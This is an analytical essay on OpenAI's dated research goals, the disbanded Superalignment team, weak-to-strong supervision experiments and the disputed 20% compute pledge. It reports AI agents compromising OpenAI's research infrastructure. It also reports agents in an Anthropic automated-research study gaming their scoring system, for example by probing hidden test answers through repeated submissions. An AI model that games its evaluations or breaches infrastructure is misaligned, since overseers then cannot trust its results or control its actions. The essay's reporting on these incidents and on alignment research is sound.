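# OpenAI's Record on Dated Research Goals and What It Says About the 2026 and 2028 Targets

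## What has OpenAI promised for 2026 and 2028, and how can such goals be scored?

On 28 October 2025, in a livestream titled "Built to benefit everyone", OpenAI gave two dates for automating its own research. It hoped to have an AI system that could work as a research intern by September 2026 and one that could work as a researcher by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* described the dates as the company's first official timeline for AI research. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached the first goal.

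The second goal is still more than a year away. OpenAI has been attaching dates to its plans for years, and the results are some guide to how seriously to take this goal. But those results are easy to misread without rules set beforehand for what counts as a hit or a miss.

### The goals as OpenAI stated them

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, presented both goals in the transcript *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (Altman, Pachocki and Zaremba, 2025). He said the company was planning for "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by September 2026. These interns would use a large amount of computing power. By March 2028 he wanted "a system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", which he also called a "fully automated AI researcher".

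Pachocki gauged progress by how long a person would need to do the tasks a model can do. He put the models of the time at about five hours and pointed to their results in the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. An intern and a researcher would presumably handle longer tasks, but he gave no number of hours for either.

Both men hedged. Pachocki said of the dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them", but added that they were how OpenAI planned and organised its work. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said "We have set goals and missed them miserably before", though he called the 2026 and 2028 goals "plausible". In a written summary on X, he said that OpenAI might totally fail. He also wrote that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, which he had not mentioned in his spoken remarks.

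Later in the broadcast a viewer asked when AGI would happen. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, though OpenAI's own definitions have varied. Pachocki doubted that AGI would arrive at a single identifiable moment. He thought that people would look back on these years as a transition, and that milestones such as beating humans at chess, then at Go, then solving mathematics problems had been arriving closer and closer together. Altman said the term had become "hugely overloaded". He found it more useful to name a goal, a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and "define what that means" than to seek a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone.

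Two people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is AGI. A claim about research projects is easier to check because the projects can be inspected, but only if the terms are defined, and no definition was given in the livestream.

The 2028 goal also matters because an AI system that does AI research would help to build its own successors. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes recursive self-improvement, or RSI, as the use of AI models to design and build the next, more capable generation with little human intervention. One possible result is superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans across most important kinds of thinking. On the livestream, Pachocki said that deep learning, the technique behind current models, might be less than a decade away from superintelligence.

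Whether that would be good news depends largely on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) divides the problem in two. Goal alignment concerns whether a system tries to accomplish the goal it has been given. Value alignment concerns whether it holds to broader principles when its instructions are unclear or in conflict, or when it meets a situation unlike its training. Part of OpenAI's case for building an automated researcher is the hope that it would also work on alignment.

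### Four kinds of dated statement

A dated goal here means a public statement that something will be achieved, delivered or provided by a stated time. The October livestream alone included several kinds: a pledge of resources, research goals, a release date and a prediction about what AI would be able to do. These fail in different ways.

Altman pledged that the nonprofit foundation would commit $25 billion to curing disease with AI and to "AI resilience", his term for helping society withstand the disruption that AI brings. Keeping a pledge requires money and a decision, but no scientific breakthrough. It fails if the money comes late, if it goes to something only loosely related, or if nobody outside can see the accounts. Altman gave no period for the $25 billion, so the foundation could spend it slowly over many years without clearly breaking its word. He was more careful about computing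 capacity. OpenAI had commitments of a little over 30 gigawatts, at a cost of about $1.4 trillion. It also had an aspiration to build one gigawatt a week, which should not be scored as a pledge because Altman said "we're not committing to this yet".

Money and effort improve the odds of meeting a research goal but cannot guarantee it. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's large training runs are experiments, and that the results sometimes surprise the people who run them. So a research goal can fail because it turns out to be too hard. It can also fail less visibly, when the deadline arrives, a system of some sort exists, and the people in charge decide that this was what they had meant all along.

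Release dates are the easiest to check, since the public can see whether a product is out. When a viewer asked Altman when in December ChatGPT's "adult mode" would arrive, he confirmed the month but said he did not know the exact day. Products are often delayed for reasons that have little to do with whether the technology works, such as a safety review, a legal question or a shortage of chips. A company can also meet a release date by releasing less than it promised, which a comparison of dates alone would miss.

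Altman thought it plausible that models would begin to make small scientific discoveries in 2026, and "medium or maybe even larger" ones by 2028. This is a prediction and commits nobody to anything. Another laboratory's model could make it come true, and OpenAI could not cancel it. Such predictions are usually hard to score because they are vague, and here it is unclear how small a discovery can be and still count.

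Confusing research goals with product launches produces bad scores. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* took the intern to be a sort of improved ChatGPT that OpenAI would provide to "the wider population" in 2026, but Pachocki had described a tool to speed up OpenAI's own researchers. A reader who relied on TechRadar might have recorded a miss in September 2026 because no such product was on sale. A reader could just as easily make the reverse error if OpenAI started selling something called a "researcher", which would be little evidence of progress toward the March 2028 goal.

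### How to score one

Scoring a goal starts with recording its exact wording, date and speaker, because the wording can change. In October 2025, the target for March 2028 was a "fully automated" researcher that delivers larger projects autonomously. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction of our research" done by AI systems "in tandem with our own researchers". If AI agents did a third of the work alongside human staff, OpenAI would meet the June target but miss the October one. In September 2026, OpenAI returned to "an automated AI researcher by March of 2028", but explained that it would work under human supervision. The October version should count as the goal and the later ones as revisions to it, because otherwise a company could choose its target after seeing its results.

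Resolution criteria are the conditions that decide whether a goal was met. For March 2028, it is still unclear how large a "larger" project must be, how often a human may step in before the work stops being autonomous, and whether the system must succeed reliably or complete just one impressive project. Kahn understands the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions, which Pachocki's wording in October did not require. A usable criterion might be that the system, given written briefs for twenty projects that would each take an experienced researcher three months, completes at least half without human help, to a standard that outside reviewers would accept from a person. These numbers are only illustrative, and OpenAI might reasonably prefer others, but it should publish them before March 2028.

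OpenAI published its fuller definition of "research intern" in the same post that announced it had reached the goal, "according to our measurements", so nobody outside the company could have used that definition to follow progress during the year.

That phrase also leaves open who judges. OpenAI's staff can see the internal systems and the failed attempts, but they have an obvious interest in the answer. Outsiders have less at stake but can see much less of the evidence. Each score should therefore include the name of whoever gave it. Each statement gets one of six marks.

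| Mark | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Met | The evidence shows that the criteria were satisfied by the deadline |
| Late | The thing arrived, but after the deadline |
| Missed | The deadline has passed, the thing has not arrived, and its owner has not dropped it |
| Abandoned | The owner withdrew the goal or stopped the work |
| Unresolved | The deadline is still ahead, or the public evidence cannot settle the matter |
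| Too vague to score | Reasonable people could not agree on what would count, or on when |

The March 2028 goal can't be scored yet. Asked about a Windows version of Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, Altman said "Some number of months, I would guess," which is too vague to score. A missed goal may still be met late, so each score needs to show the date it was made. It also helps to settle small conventions early, such as counting "by September" as through the last day of the month.

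For a goal that was eventually met, the slip ratio is the time it actually took divided by the time announced for it. If a company says on 1 January that a translation app will be ready in four months, and releases it on 1 September, after eight months, the slip ratio is 8 ÷ 4 = 2. A ratio of 1 means the goal was met on time, above 1 means it was late, and below 1 means it was early.

Dividing the actual time by the promised time makes short and long promises comparable. A month's delay doubles a one-month schedule but adds only about 4% to a two-year one. From the livestream to the end of March 2028 is about 29 months, so a slip ratio of 1.5 would put the automated researcher in the middle of 2029, and a ratio of 2 at the end of August 2030. An unfinished project has only a minimum ratio, which grows as time passes. If the translation app is still missing after a year, for example, its ratio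 will be at least 3. Averaging only finished projects leaves out the worst cases and makes a company look more punctual than it is.

### Two traps

People remember OpenAI's missed deadlines more easily than the ones it met, because a product that arrives on time is rarely news. Altman's line about missing goals "miserably" adds to this bias by prompting people to look for the misses he had in mind, though he named none. A list of misses gathered this way shows that OpenAI can miss its dates, but not how often it does. Measuring that requires a base rate, the share of comparable statements that had a given outcome.

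A scorer can reduce selection bias by choosing the sources first, such as a particular set of broadcasts and blog posts, and scoring every dated statement in them, including the forgettable ones. The count would then include two little-known predictions from the October livestream. Pachocki expected a model dramatically better at writing than GPT-4.5 within the following year, and Altman expected "huge steps forward" in capability within about six months. Leaving these out because they are boring would bias the count, as would leaving out predictions because they came true. Admirers can also bias it by remembering only the launches that went well.

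The other mistake is to treat a hedged remark as a promise, which some press coverage did within a day. Altman had said "plausible", but the headline of Bellan (2025), *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*, changed this to "will have". The next day The Information called the goals a "very specific prediction". They did name specific months, but they were less specific about what was supposed to exist by then. The Decoder kept closer to the original, with "plans" and "aims".

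Altman, like the journalists, later dropped the caveats. On 29 September 2026, he told developers at OpenAI's annual conference that the company had predicted a year earlier that it would reach the intern goal within twelve months, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*. "A few weeks ago we reached that goal," he said. He could have cited the original caveat, "we may be totally wrong," if OpenAI had missed the goal. Using a hedge this way lets a speaker take credit for a success while avoiding blame for a failure.

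The record should therefore keep the hedge next to the words it qualifies, whatever happens. The hedge doesn't affect whether the goal was met, but it does affect how to judge a miss. If March 2028 passes without an automated researcher, OpenAI will have missed a goal it called plausible, which is a lesser fault than breaking a promise. "Plausible" is also too vague for any single outcome to prove it wrong. But if most of the things OpenAI calls plausible fail to happen on time, readers will know to discount the word.

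## What became of the plan to solve superintelligence alignment by July 2027?

On 5 July 2023, more than two years before the October 2025 livestream, OpenAI set a dated research goal that was arguably harder than building an automated researcher. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, called Superalignment, that would try to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", which meant finding out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the effort a fifth of the computing capacity it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, wrote the announcement and led the team.

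### The plan

In 2023, developers aligned chatbots mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. Nobody can properly check a million lines of complicated code, so a model much more capable than its supervisors could learn to produce work that merely looks right. Leike and Sutskever wrote that such techniques would not scale to superintelligence.

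The team planned to have AI do most of the research. It would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", align it, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align successive generations of more capable systems. To align this researcher, the team first needed a training method that worked even on tasks too hard for people to judge. One candidate was scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. The team then had to validate the trained model by automatically searching for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in its internal workings. Finally, the team would stress-test the process by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether its checks caught them.

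Leike and Sutskever wrote in a footnote that solving the problem would include providing "evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community". This test is better than anything OpenAI attached to its 2025 goals when it announced them, because outsiders decide whether it is met. It is loose, though it can still show a clear failure. OpenAI didn't say how many researchers it had to convince, or which ones, and alignment researchers disagree even about which lines of work are promising.

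Leike and Sutskever called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and wrote that success was not guaranteed. They hoped that even if they did not reach very high confidence in their solutions, their findings would still help OpenAI and other researchers plan.

### What Leike expected

That summer, Leike gave a fuller timetable in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan. By mid-2025, he wanted a good sense of which techniques could align the automated researcher, so that the remaining work would be mostly engineering. He wanted the researcher mostly done by mid-2026, leaving a year to use it on aligning superintelligence. The timetable assumed that someone would have built a capable enough model by then. His team had tried GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, on alignment research and found it "just not very useful".

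Leike set a high bar for automation. A system that did half of the team's tasks would only double its output, since people would still have to do the other half. To multiply output a hundredfold, the system would have to do about 99% of the tasks. Leike expected the human team, then about 20 people, to stay below a hundred, while the automated part grew to the equivalent of millions of people.

Leike told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nobody knew how much time there would be before AI became far more capable, so the team had chosen four years as "an ambitious deadline that we still think we could actually meet". When Wiblin suggested that this was a best-case scenario, Leike answered that a lot can be done in four years.

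Leike told Filan that he gave 85% odds to some version of the plan eventually aligning superintelligence, up from perhaps 60% a year earlier. That estimate had no deadline. When Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that put the chance of success at 15%, Leike replied that the market was about success within four years, which could be much harder. He gave no odds of his own for meeting the deadline.

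Leike had several reasons for optimism. Language models already contained a lot of knowledge about what people value. Training with human feedback had worked far better than he expected, and people preferred a small model trained that way to one a hundred times larger trained without it. He also argued that judging research is easier than doing it, just as choosing a good smartphone is easier than making one. And his team only had to align a system about as smart as its own members. He said in *Jan Leike on OpenAI’s massive push to make superintelligence safe* that he didn't "have an answer" for aligning superintelligence itself, and that perhaps no human alive could solve that problem. Each generation of aligned AI would have to work out how to align the next.

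One objection to the plan is that people can't safely rely on an AI system's advice about making AI trustworthy if they can't tell whether that system is trustworthy. Filan raised a version of this about AI critics, the models that point out flaws in other models' work. Training might teach critics to write criticism that sounds good to people, and a person helped by such a critic would then reward more of the same. Leike agreed that this was one of the main things the team had to figure out. He hoped to measure it by training a deceptive model and seeing whether the critics exposed it, which they might not have done.

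### The weak-to-strong experiments

The team published its first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), in December 2023, five months after the announcement. Nobody had a superhuman model to supervise, so the team studied a small model supervising a large one as a stand-in. They first trained a small model on a task with correct answers, then had it label new examples. They trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

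The large model might simply have copied its supervisor's mistakes. Or it might have drawn on what it already knew and done better than its teacher. To measure which, the researchers calculated the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The ceiling is the score the large model gets when trained on correct answers. If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student gets 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 missing points, or 0.75 of the gap. A value of 0 means the student did no better than the supervisor.

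Burns and colleagues tried this on 22 sets of language questions, on chess puzzles, and on the data OpenAI used to teach ChatGPT which answers people prefer. Students nearly always beat their supervisors. On the language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when supervised by a model at the level of the much older GPT-2. The researchers also made a small change to the training, rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions even where they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%.

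In chess, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the performance gap, while students only slightly larger than their supervisors could recover more than 40%. Results improved when a large difference in size was split into steps, with each model teaching a slightly larger one. This gave some support to Leike's idea of aligning AI one generation at a time, but the method helped little on the language questions and not at all on the ChatGPT data.

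The method did worst on the ChatGPT data, the closest of the three to how developers align a chatbot. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Combining two improvements raised this to 30% to 40%, but one of the improvements used the correct answers to decide when to stop training, and nobody would have those answers when supervising a superhuman model.

Burns and colleagues gave two reasons their results might look too good. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they may copy human errors more readily than GPT-4 copied those of a small model. GPT-4's training data also included plenty of human-level work on these tasks, whereas a superhuman model's abilities might be harder to draw out because no person had ever demonstrated them. The researchers concluded that "we will need qualitatively new techniques to solve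 superalignment". EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later tried several ways of improving on the basic method, and only the confidence reward showed possible signs of helping consistently.

The researchers wrote that they did not fully know what would convince them that they had a solution. They expected to need experiments that resembled the real problem more closely, methods that worked at larger scale, and a scientific understanding of when and why those methods worked. They did not think high benchmark scores alone would be enough. Five months into a four-year programme, the team had a way to measure one part of the problem and some encouraging results, but no detailed version of the test in the footnote. OpenAI also offered $10 million in grants for outside research on aligning superhuman AI, according to its *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023).

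### How the team ended

Sutskever had already stopped working on the project. In November 2023 he and other board members voted to fire Altman, and he never came back to work after Altman's return. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites people familiar with the team who said Sutskever played no role in directing it after that month, contradicting reports that he was still co-leading it remotely.

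In mid-May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI, and Leike resigned within days. The company then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the Superalignment team and moving them to other jobs within the company. The team had lasted a little over ten months of its planned 48.

Leike explained his resignation on X, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, "until we reached a breaking point". He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sutskever's farewell was much warmer, and he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Neither man said that alignment had proved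 scientifically hopeless. The programme broke up over priorities and people, and a forecast based only on technical difficulty would miss that kind of failure.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and replied that OpenAI's safety work had to keep improving as each new model raised the stakes. They wanted a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing. Kahn read this as a shift in emphasis from theoretical work on controlling much more powerful future models to testing the models OpenAI was then developing. Superalignment existed to work on problems that current models did not yet pose, so if Kahn was right, OpenAI had changed its research strategy as well as its structure.

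### Who took over the work

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024) reports that OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to help the company achieve its safety goals. Google and Meta had also scattered safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), and all the companies argued that such work does more good throughout a company than in a separate team. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions. The companies' case is reasonable, but the critics have the stronger point for a goal with a deadline. Someone has to be responsible for finishing by July 2027, and after May 2024 OpenAI no longer had a team with that job.

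Eleven days after news of the Superalignment team's breakup, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reported that Altman would lead a new group with the same mission. But overseeing safety is a different job from trying to invent an alignment method. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 staff who had worked on AGI safety remained. His figure is one former employee's estimate and covers more than the Superalignment team, but it suggests that moving people to other teams did not keep them all at the company.

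By September 2026, alignment had become part of how OpenAI trained and ran its models. In a post, OpenAI wrote that it had moved safety work deeper into the development of each model and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. In July it had discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It responded by tightening restrictions and pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. This is serious safety work and fits what Altman and Brockman had described in 2024, but it deals with the systems OpenAI already has. OpenAI named no team or date in the post for aligning superintelligence.

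OpenAI still has part of the old plan, since it hopes that its automated researcher, due by March 2028, will also work on alignment. Leike had wanted his version mostly done by mid-2026, three years after the announcement. If the new system arrives in March 2028, it will have taken about 57 months instead of 36, a slip ratio of about 1.6. The comparison is rough, because Leike's date was a planning milestone that depended on progress in capabilities. It is also generous to OpenAI, since a system can be good at research without being trustworthy enough to do alignment research. OpenAI's target for the automated researcher is now eight months after July 2027, the date by which it had planned to have solved alignment with such a system.

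### Where the goal stands

As of December 2026, the goal is unresolved. Its deadline is seven months away, and OpenAI did not withdraw it when it spoke of integrating the work. However, OpenAI abandoned the dedicated programme in May 2024. Both facts belong in the record, because leaving out the programme's end would make the record look better than it is, while reporting only that would count the goal as missed before its deadline.

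OpenAI is far more likely to miss this target than to meet it. In September 2026, it wrote that it did not yet know "how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI", and that it could not assume progress in alignment would keep up with progress in capabilities. Aligning recursive self-improvement (RSI) isn't quite the same task as aligning superintelligence, but a company with a convincing solution to the latter would be very unlikely to describe its position this way. Kahn reported that, that same weekend, Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

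Outsiders, whose opinion counts under the footnote, were not convinced either. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, discussed the companies' alignment plans on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026. According to Tom Reed's summary, Irving thinks the plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence they would still work once AI goes beyond human level. The 2023 goal was about AI beyond that level. Irving is only one expert, but he is fairly open to the plans and thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years.

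A sudden jump in automated research could still make the deadline achievable. Seven months is a long time at the present pace of AI, and Leike always expected most of the progress to come at the end, once machines were doing the work. But sceptical researchers would also have to accept the solution, and they would need time to test it. If another company found it, OpenAI could say that the problem was solved by July 2027, but not that its own programme had solved it.

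Leike told Filan that if the team failed, "we have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal". He no longer works at OpenAI, so someone else there would have to make that announcement.

### The automated alignment researcher at Anthropic

Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who both worked on the 2023 paper, returned to the same problem at Anthropic, a rival AI company. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), by Wen, Qiu and colleagues including both men, describes handing research on weak-to-strong supervision to AI agents. The team ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each in its own isolated workspace. The agents proposed ideas, wrote code, trained models and analysed the results, then shared their findings on a common forum. The researchers prescribed no workflow, but they gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction to explore, because agents without one soon converged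 on a few approaches and made slower progress.

The task was to train a model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) using labels from a model one-eighth that size. The data recorded which chatbot answers people preferred, the same kind of data that Burns and colleagues had struggled with. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap at best. The agents recovered 97% in five days, with 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

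That is a remarkable result, but it doesn't show that a machine is four times as good as a human alignment researcher, because the two people were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and put in far more hours. The agents could also submit unlimited answers to the scoring system, which let them adapt their methods to the test. Trying the ideas on other problems is a fairer check. The best one worked on both mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. The researchers tried a third, also among the agents' better ideas, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected that they had not drawn enough information out of the model, but they had not tried richer ways of doing so.

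The agents also cheated. On the mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was often correct, so it could score well without learning anything from the weak supervisor. On the coding problems, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some recovered hidden test answers by changing a single prediction, resubmitting, and checking whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others.

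Even so, Anthropic has reached part of the 2023 plan's intermediate aim, at about the time Leike had hoped for. Its agents outdid human researchers on one alignment problem with a clear measure of success. Humans still do most of the work of choosing the problem and designing the score, and Wen and colleagues now regard designing good tests as the main bottleneck. The other part of the aim was trust. Leike said in 2023 that other people would build capable AI researchers anyway, and that Superalignment's job was to make them trustworthy enough to rely on. Anthropic's researchers caught their agents cheating because the researchers could still read the code and understand the tricks. They expect agents rewarded only for results to eventually produce ideas that people find hard to check.

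## Was the 20 percent compute pledge kept?

OpenAI's pledge of computing power for superintelligence alignment should have been easier to meet than the research goal it supported, because the company already had the chips and only had to decide who would use them. Yet less than a year later, people who knew the Superalignment team's work said the team had never received close to 20 percent. OpenAI replied that it was keeping the pledge. Both accounts could be true, because the pledge can be read as promising very different amounts of computing power.

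### What OpenAI promised

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. Compute means computing capacity, and the secured compute was the capacity OpenAI owned or had contracted for by then. The four years end in July 2027, which is also the deadline for the research goal.

The words "to date" limit the pledge to a share of what OpenAI had in July 2023, so chips it ordered in 2025 would not increase the amount pledged. Leike described the pledge the same way to Filan that month, as a fifth of "the compute secured so far". But the South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating a fifth of the computing power "it has secured over the next four years", which could include chips it had not yet bought. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes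 a remark by Leike on Twitter that gives no date limit at all, "20% of compute is not a small amount".

It's also unclear how to spread the fifth over four years, because compute can mean either machines or the hours of work they do. The pledge could mean the use of a fifth of the machines for all four years, or a fifth of a fixed stock of computing hours, handed over in instalments during that time.

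According to a source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

### How far apart the readings are

Suppose OpenAI's machines can do 100 units of computing in the first year, and that this capacity triples every year. Over four years, they can do 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units, or 4,000 in all. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of OpenAI's real capacity.

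Under Reading A, alignment gets a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 capacity every year. Under Reading B, it gets a fifth of one year's computing at the 2023 level in total, spread evenly over four years. Under Reading C, it gets a fifth of whatever capacity OpenAI has each year. The table gives the units owed each year, with their share of that year's capacity in brackets.

| Year | Total capacity | Reading A | Reading B | Reading C |
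|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 20 (20%) |
| 2 | 300 | 20 (6.7%) | 5 (1.7%) | 60 (20%) |
| 3 | 900 | 20 (2.2%) | 5 (0.6%) | 180 (20%) |
| 4 | 2,700 | 20 (0.7%) | 5 (0.2%) | 540 (20%) |
| All four | 4,000 | 80 (2%) | 20 (0.5%) | 800 (20%) |

Reading C amounts to ten times as much compute as Reading A and forty times as much as Reading B. The difference between A and C comes entirely from growth. If capacity stayed at 100 units a year, both would be 80 units, and a reader in July 2023 who wasn't thinking about growth would have had no reason to distinguish them. If capacity doubled each year instead of tripling, Reading A would be about 5% of the four-year total and Reading B 1.3%.

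Secured compute also includes machines that OpenAI had contracted for by July 2023 but did not yet have. If those contracts raised capacity to 200 units a year from the second year on, the compute secured by July 2023 would total 700 units over the four years. A fifth of that would be 140 units, or 3.5% of the 4,000. OpenAI gave no figure for its secured capacity when it made the pledge, so outsiders could not do this calculation with real numbers.

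Reading C is hard to reconcile with the words "to date". Reading A seems more natural than Reading B, because people usually speak of securing capacity and dedicating part of it for a period. It would also require a substantial effort at the start, which fits the urgency of the announcement. But the wording also allows Reading B, and a company that wanted to owe as little as possible could defend it.

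### What the team received

About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never set aside the promised compute. The team instead got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for new projects, between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and the sources said Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

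All the sources agreed that the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. One said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas, though the team did publish the weak-to-strong experiments.

The sources disagreed about when the compute shortages began. Five backed Leike's public account of struggling for compute and said the problem got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Sutskever's absence left the team without anyone influential enough to argue for its share. Another source said the shortages had been there from the start. That account is more damaging to OpenAI because it suggests the company announced the commitment without ever arranging to meet it.

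A later investigation, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 profile of Altman in The New Yorker, supports the more damaging account. The blogger thezvi reproduces the passage about the team in *OpenAI #16*. Farrow and Marantz reported that when Leike complained to Murati about the shortage, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told them that its actual resources were between 1% and 2% "of the company's compute". A researcher on the team said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

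The 1% to 2% and the promised 20% are shares of different totals, so they aren't directly comparable, though Tech Brew compared them in its summary of the profile. OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, whereas the New Yorker figure is a share of the company's compute, with no date or period given. The most natural interpretation is that the company's compute here means what OpenAI was running while the team existed, from July 2023 to May 2024, when the total was probably growing.

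In the example, 1% to 2% of the first year's capacity is 1 to 2 units, while Reading A requires 20. If the sources meant the larger capacity a year later, the team would have been getting 3 to 6 units a year. That is still less than a third of the amount due under Reading A, but it could cover the 5 units due under Reading B. The New Yorker figure therefore shows a large shortfall under Reading A, the more natural reading, but does not prove one under Reading B, which requires the least compute.

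Reading A also comes to 2% of all the compute in the example, but that figure is an average over four years of rapid growth. The share starts at 20% and falls below 1% by the end. The team existed only in the first year, when its share should have been highest, so the 2% average doesn't show that it got roughly what it was owed.

A better defence is that OpenAI meant to provide most of the compute later, but this doesn't explain why managers kept refusing requests from researchers who had uses for the chips. Saving much of the compute for the final year would have made sense, because Leike's automated researcher would have needed enormous computing power only near the end, and a small team doing early experiments might not have been able to use a fifth of the company's machines productively. But the defence also fits badly with what Murati reportedly said. An executive who planned to deliver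 the compute in 2026 would have told Leike to wait, rather than say the commitment had never been realistic.

This evidence calls for some caution. Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or the equity they had already earned. People on a team that has lost a budget fight are also likely to remember it bitterly. The four people in The New Yorker may include some of Kahn's six, so the two articles shouldn't be counted as having ten separate witnesses. Still, Leike complained publicly under his own name, and two sets of reporters working almost two years apart heard much the same story. Kahn's article compares the team's compute with the right total but gives no exact figure. The New Yorker profile does give a figure, though it is less certain what total that figure refers to. Together, the articles make it very likely that the team got far less than a fifth of the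 2023 capacity.

As a promise to the team, the pledge counts as "abandoned" because OpenAI could not make up the shortfall after disbanding the team. This judgment comes from former insiders and the reporters who interviewed them.

Although the compute didn't arrive, Leike told The New Yorker that the promise "was a pretty effective retention tool". thezvi argues that the episode is serious because OpenAI volunteered the promise, people acted on it, and the company then told them it had never been realistic. A researcher who turned down another job because of the promise could not get that time back, whatever OpenAI did with its compute in 2027.

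### OpenAI's answer to the senators

Kahn's article soon reached Congress. In a letter dated 22 July (US Senate, 2024), Brian Schatz and four other senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it would not honour the commitment, what the actual percentage would be.

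The senators' question was less precise than OpenAI's pledge. They left out "secured to date", so the pledge sounded like a fifth of all the company's compute rather than a fifth of its 2023 capacity. They also asked about AI safety in general, although OpenAI had promised the compute for superintelligence alignment. OpenAI could correct the misunderstanding or take advantage of it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company had committed at least 20 percent of the computing resources it "had secured" to AI safety over a "multi-year period". He said the commitment had always been meant for safety work across the company, not for a single team, and that OpenAI was still upholding it. In his paragraph on the pledge, he described no steps and gave no percentage for the computing resources OpenAI had used so far.

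The words "had secured" kept Kwon's answer consistent with the original base, but a senator could easily have missed their significance. Statements soon after left them out. NDTV (2024) reported that OpenAI would keep its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research. It also quoted a 1 August post in which Altman said OpenAI would give "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety work throughout the company. Taken literally, that is close to Reading C, which is 800 units in the example, compared with between 20 and 140 for the original pledge. Altman introduced it with "as we said last july", so he probably did not intend a new and much larger promise, but anyone who read only his post would have had good reason to expect one.

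One critic who followed OpenAI's safety commitments said it was gaslighting to claim that the pledge was never just for the team. The critic argued that OpenAI had announced the compute together with the new team, and that people inside and outside the company had understood the compute to be for that team.

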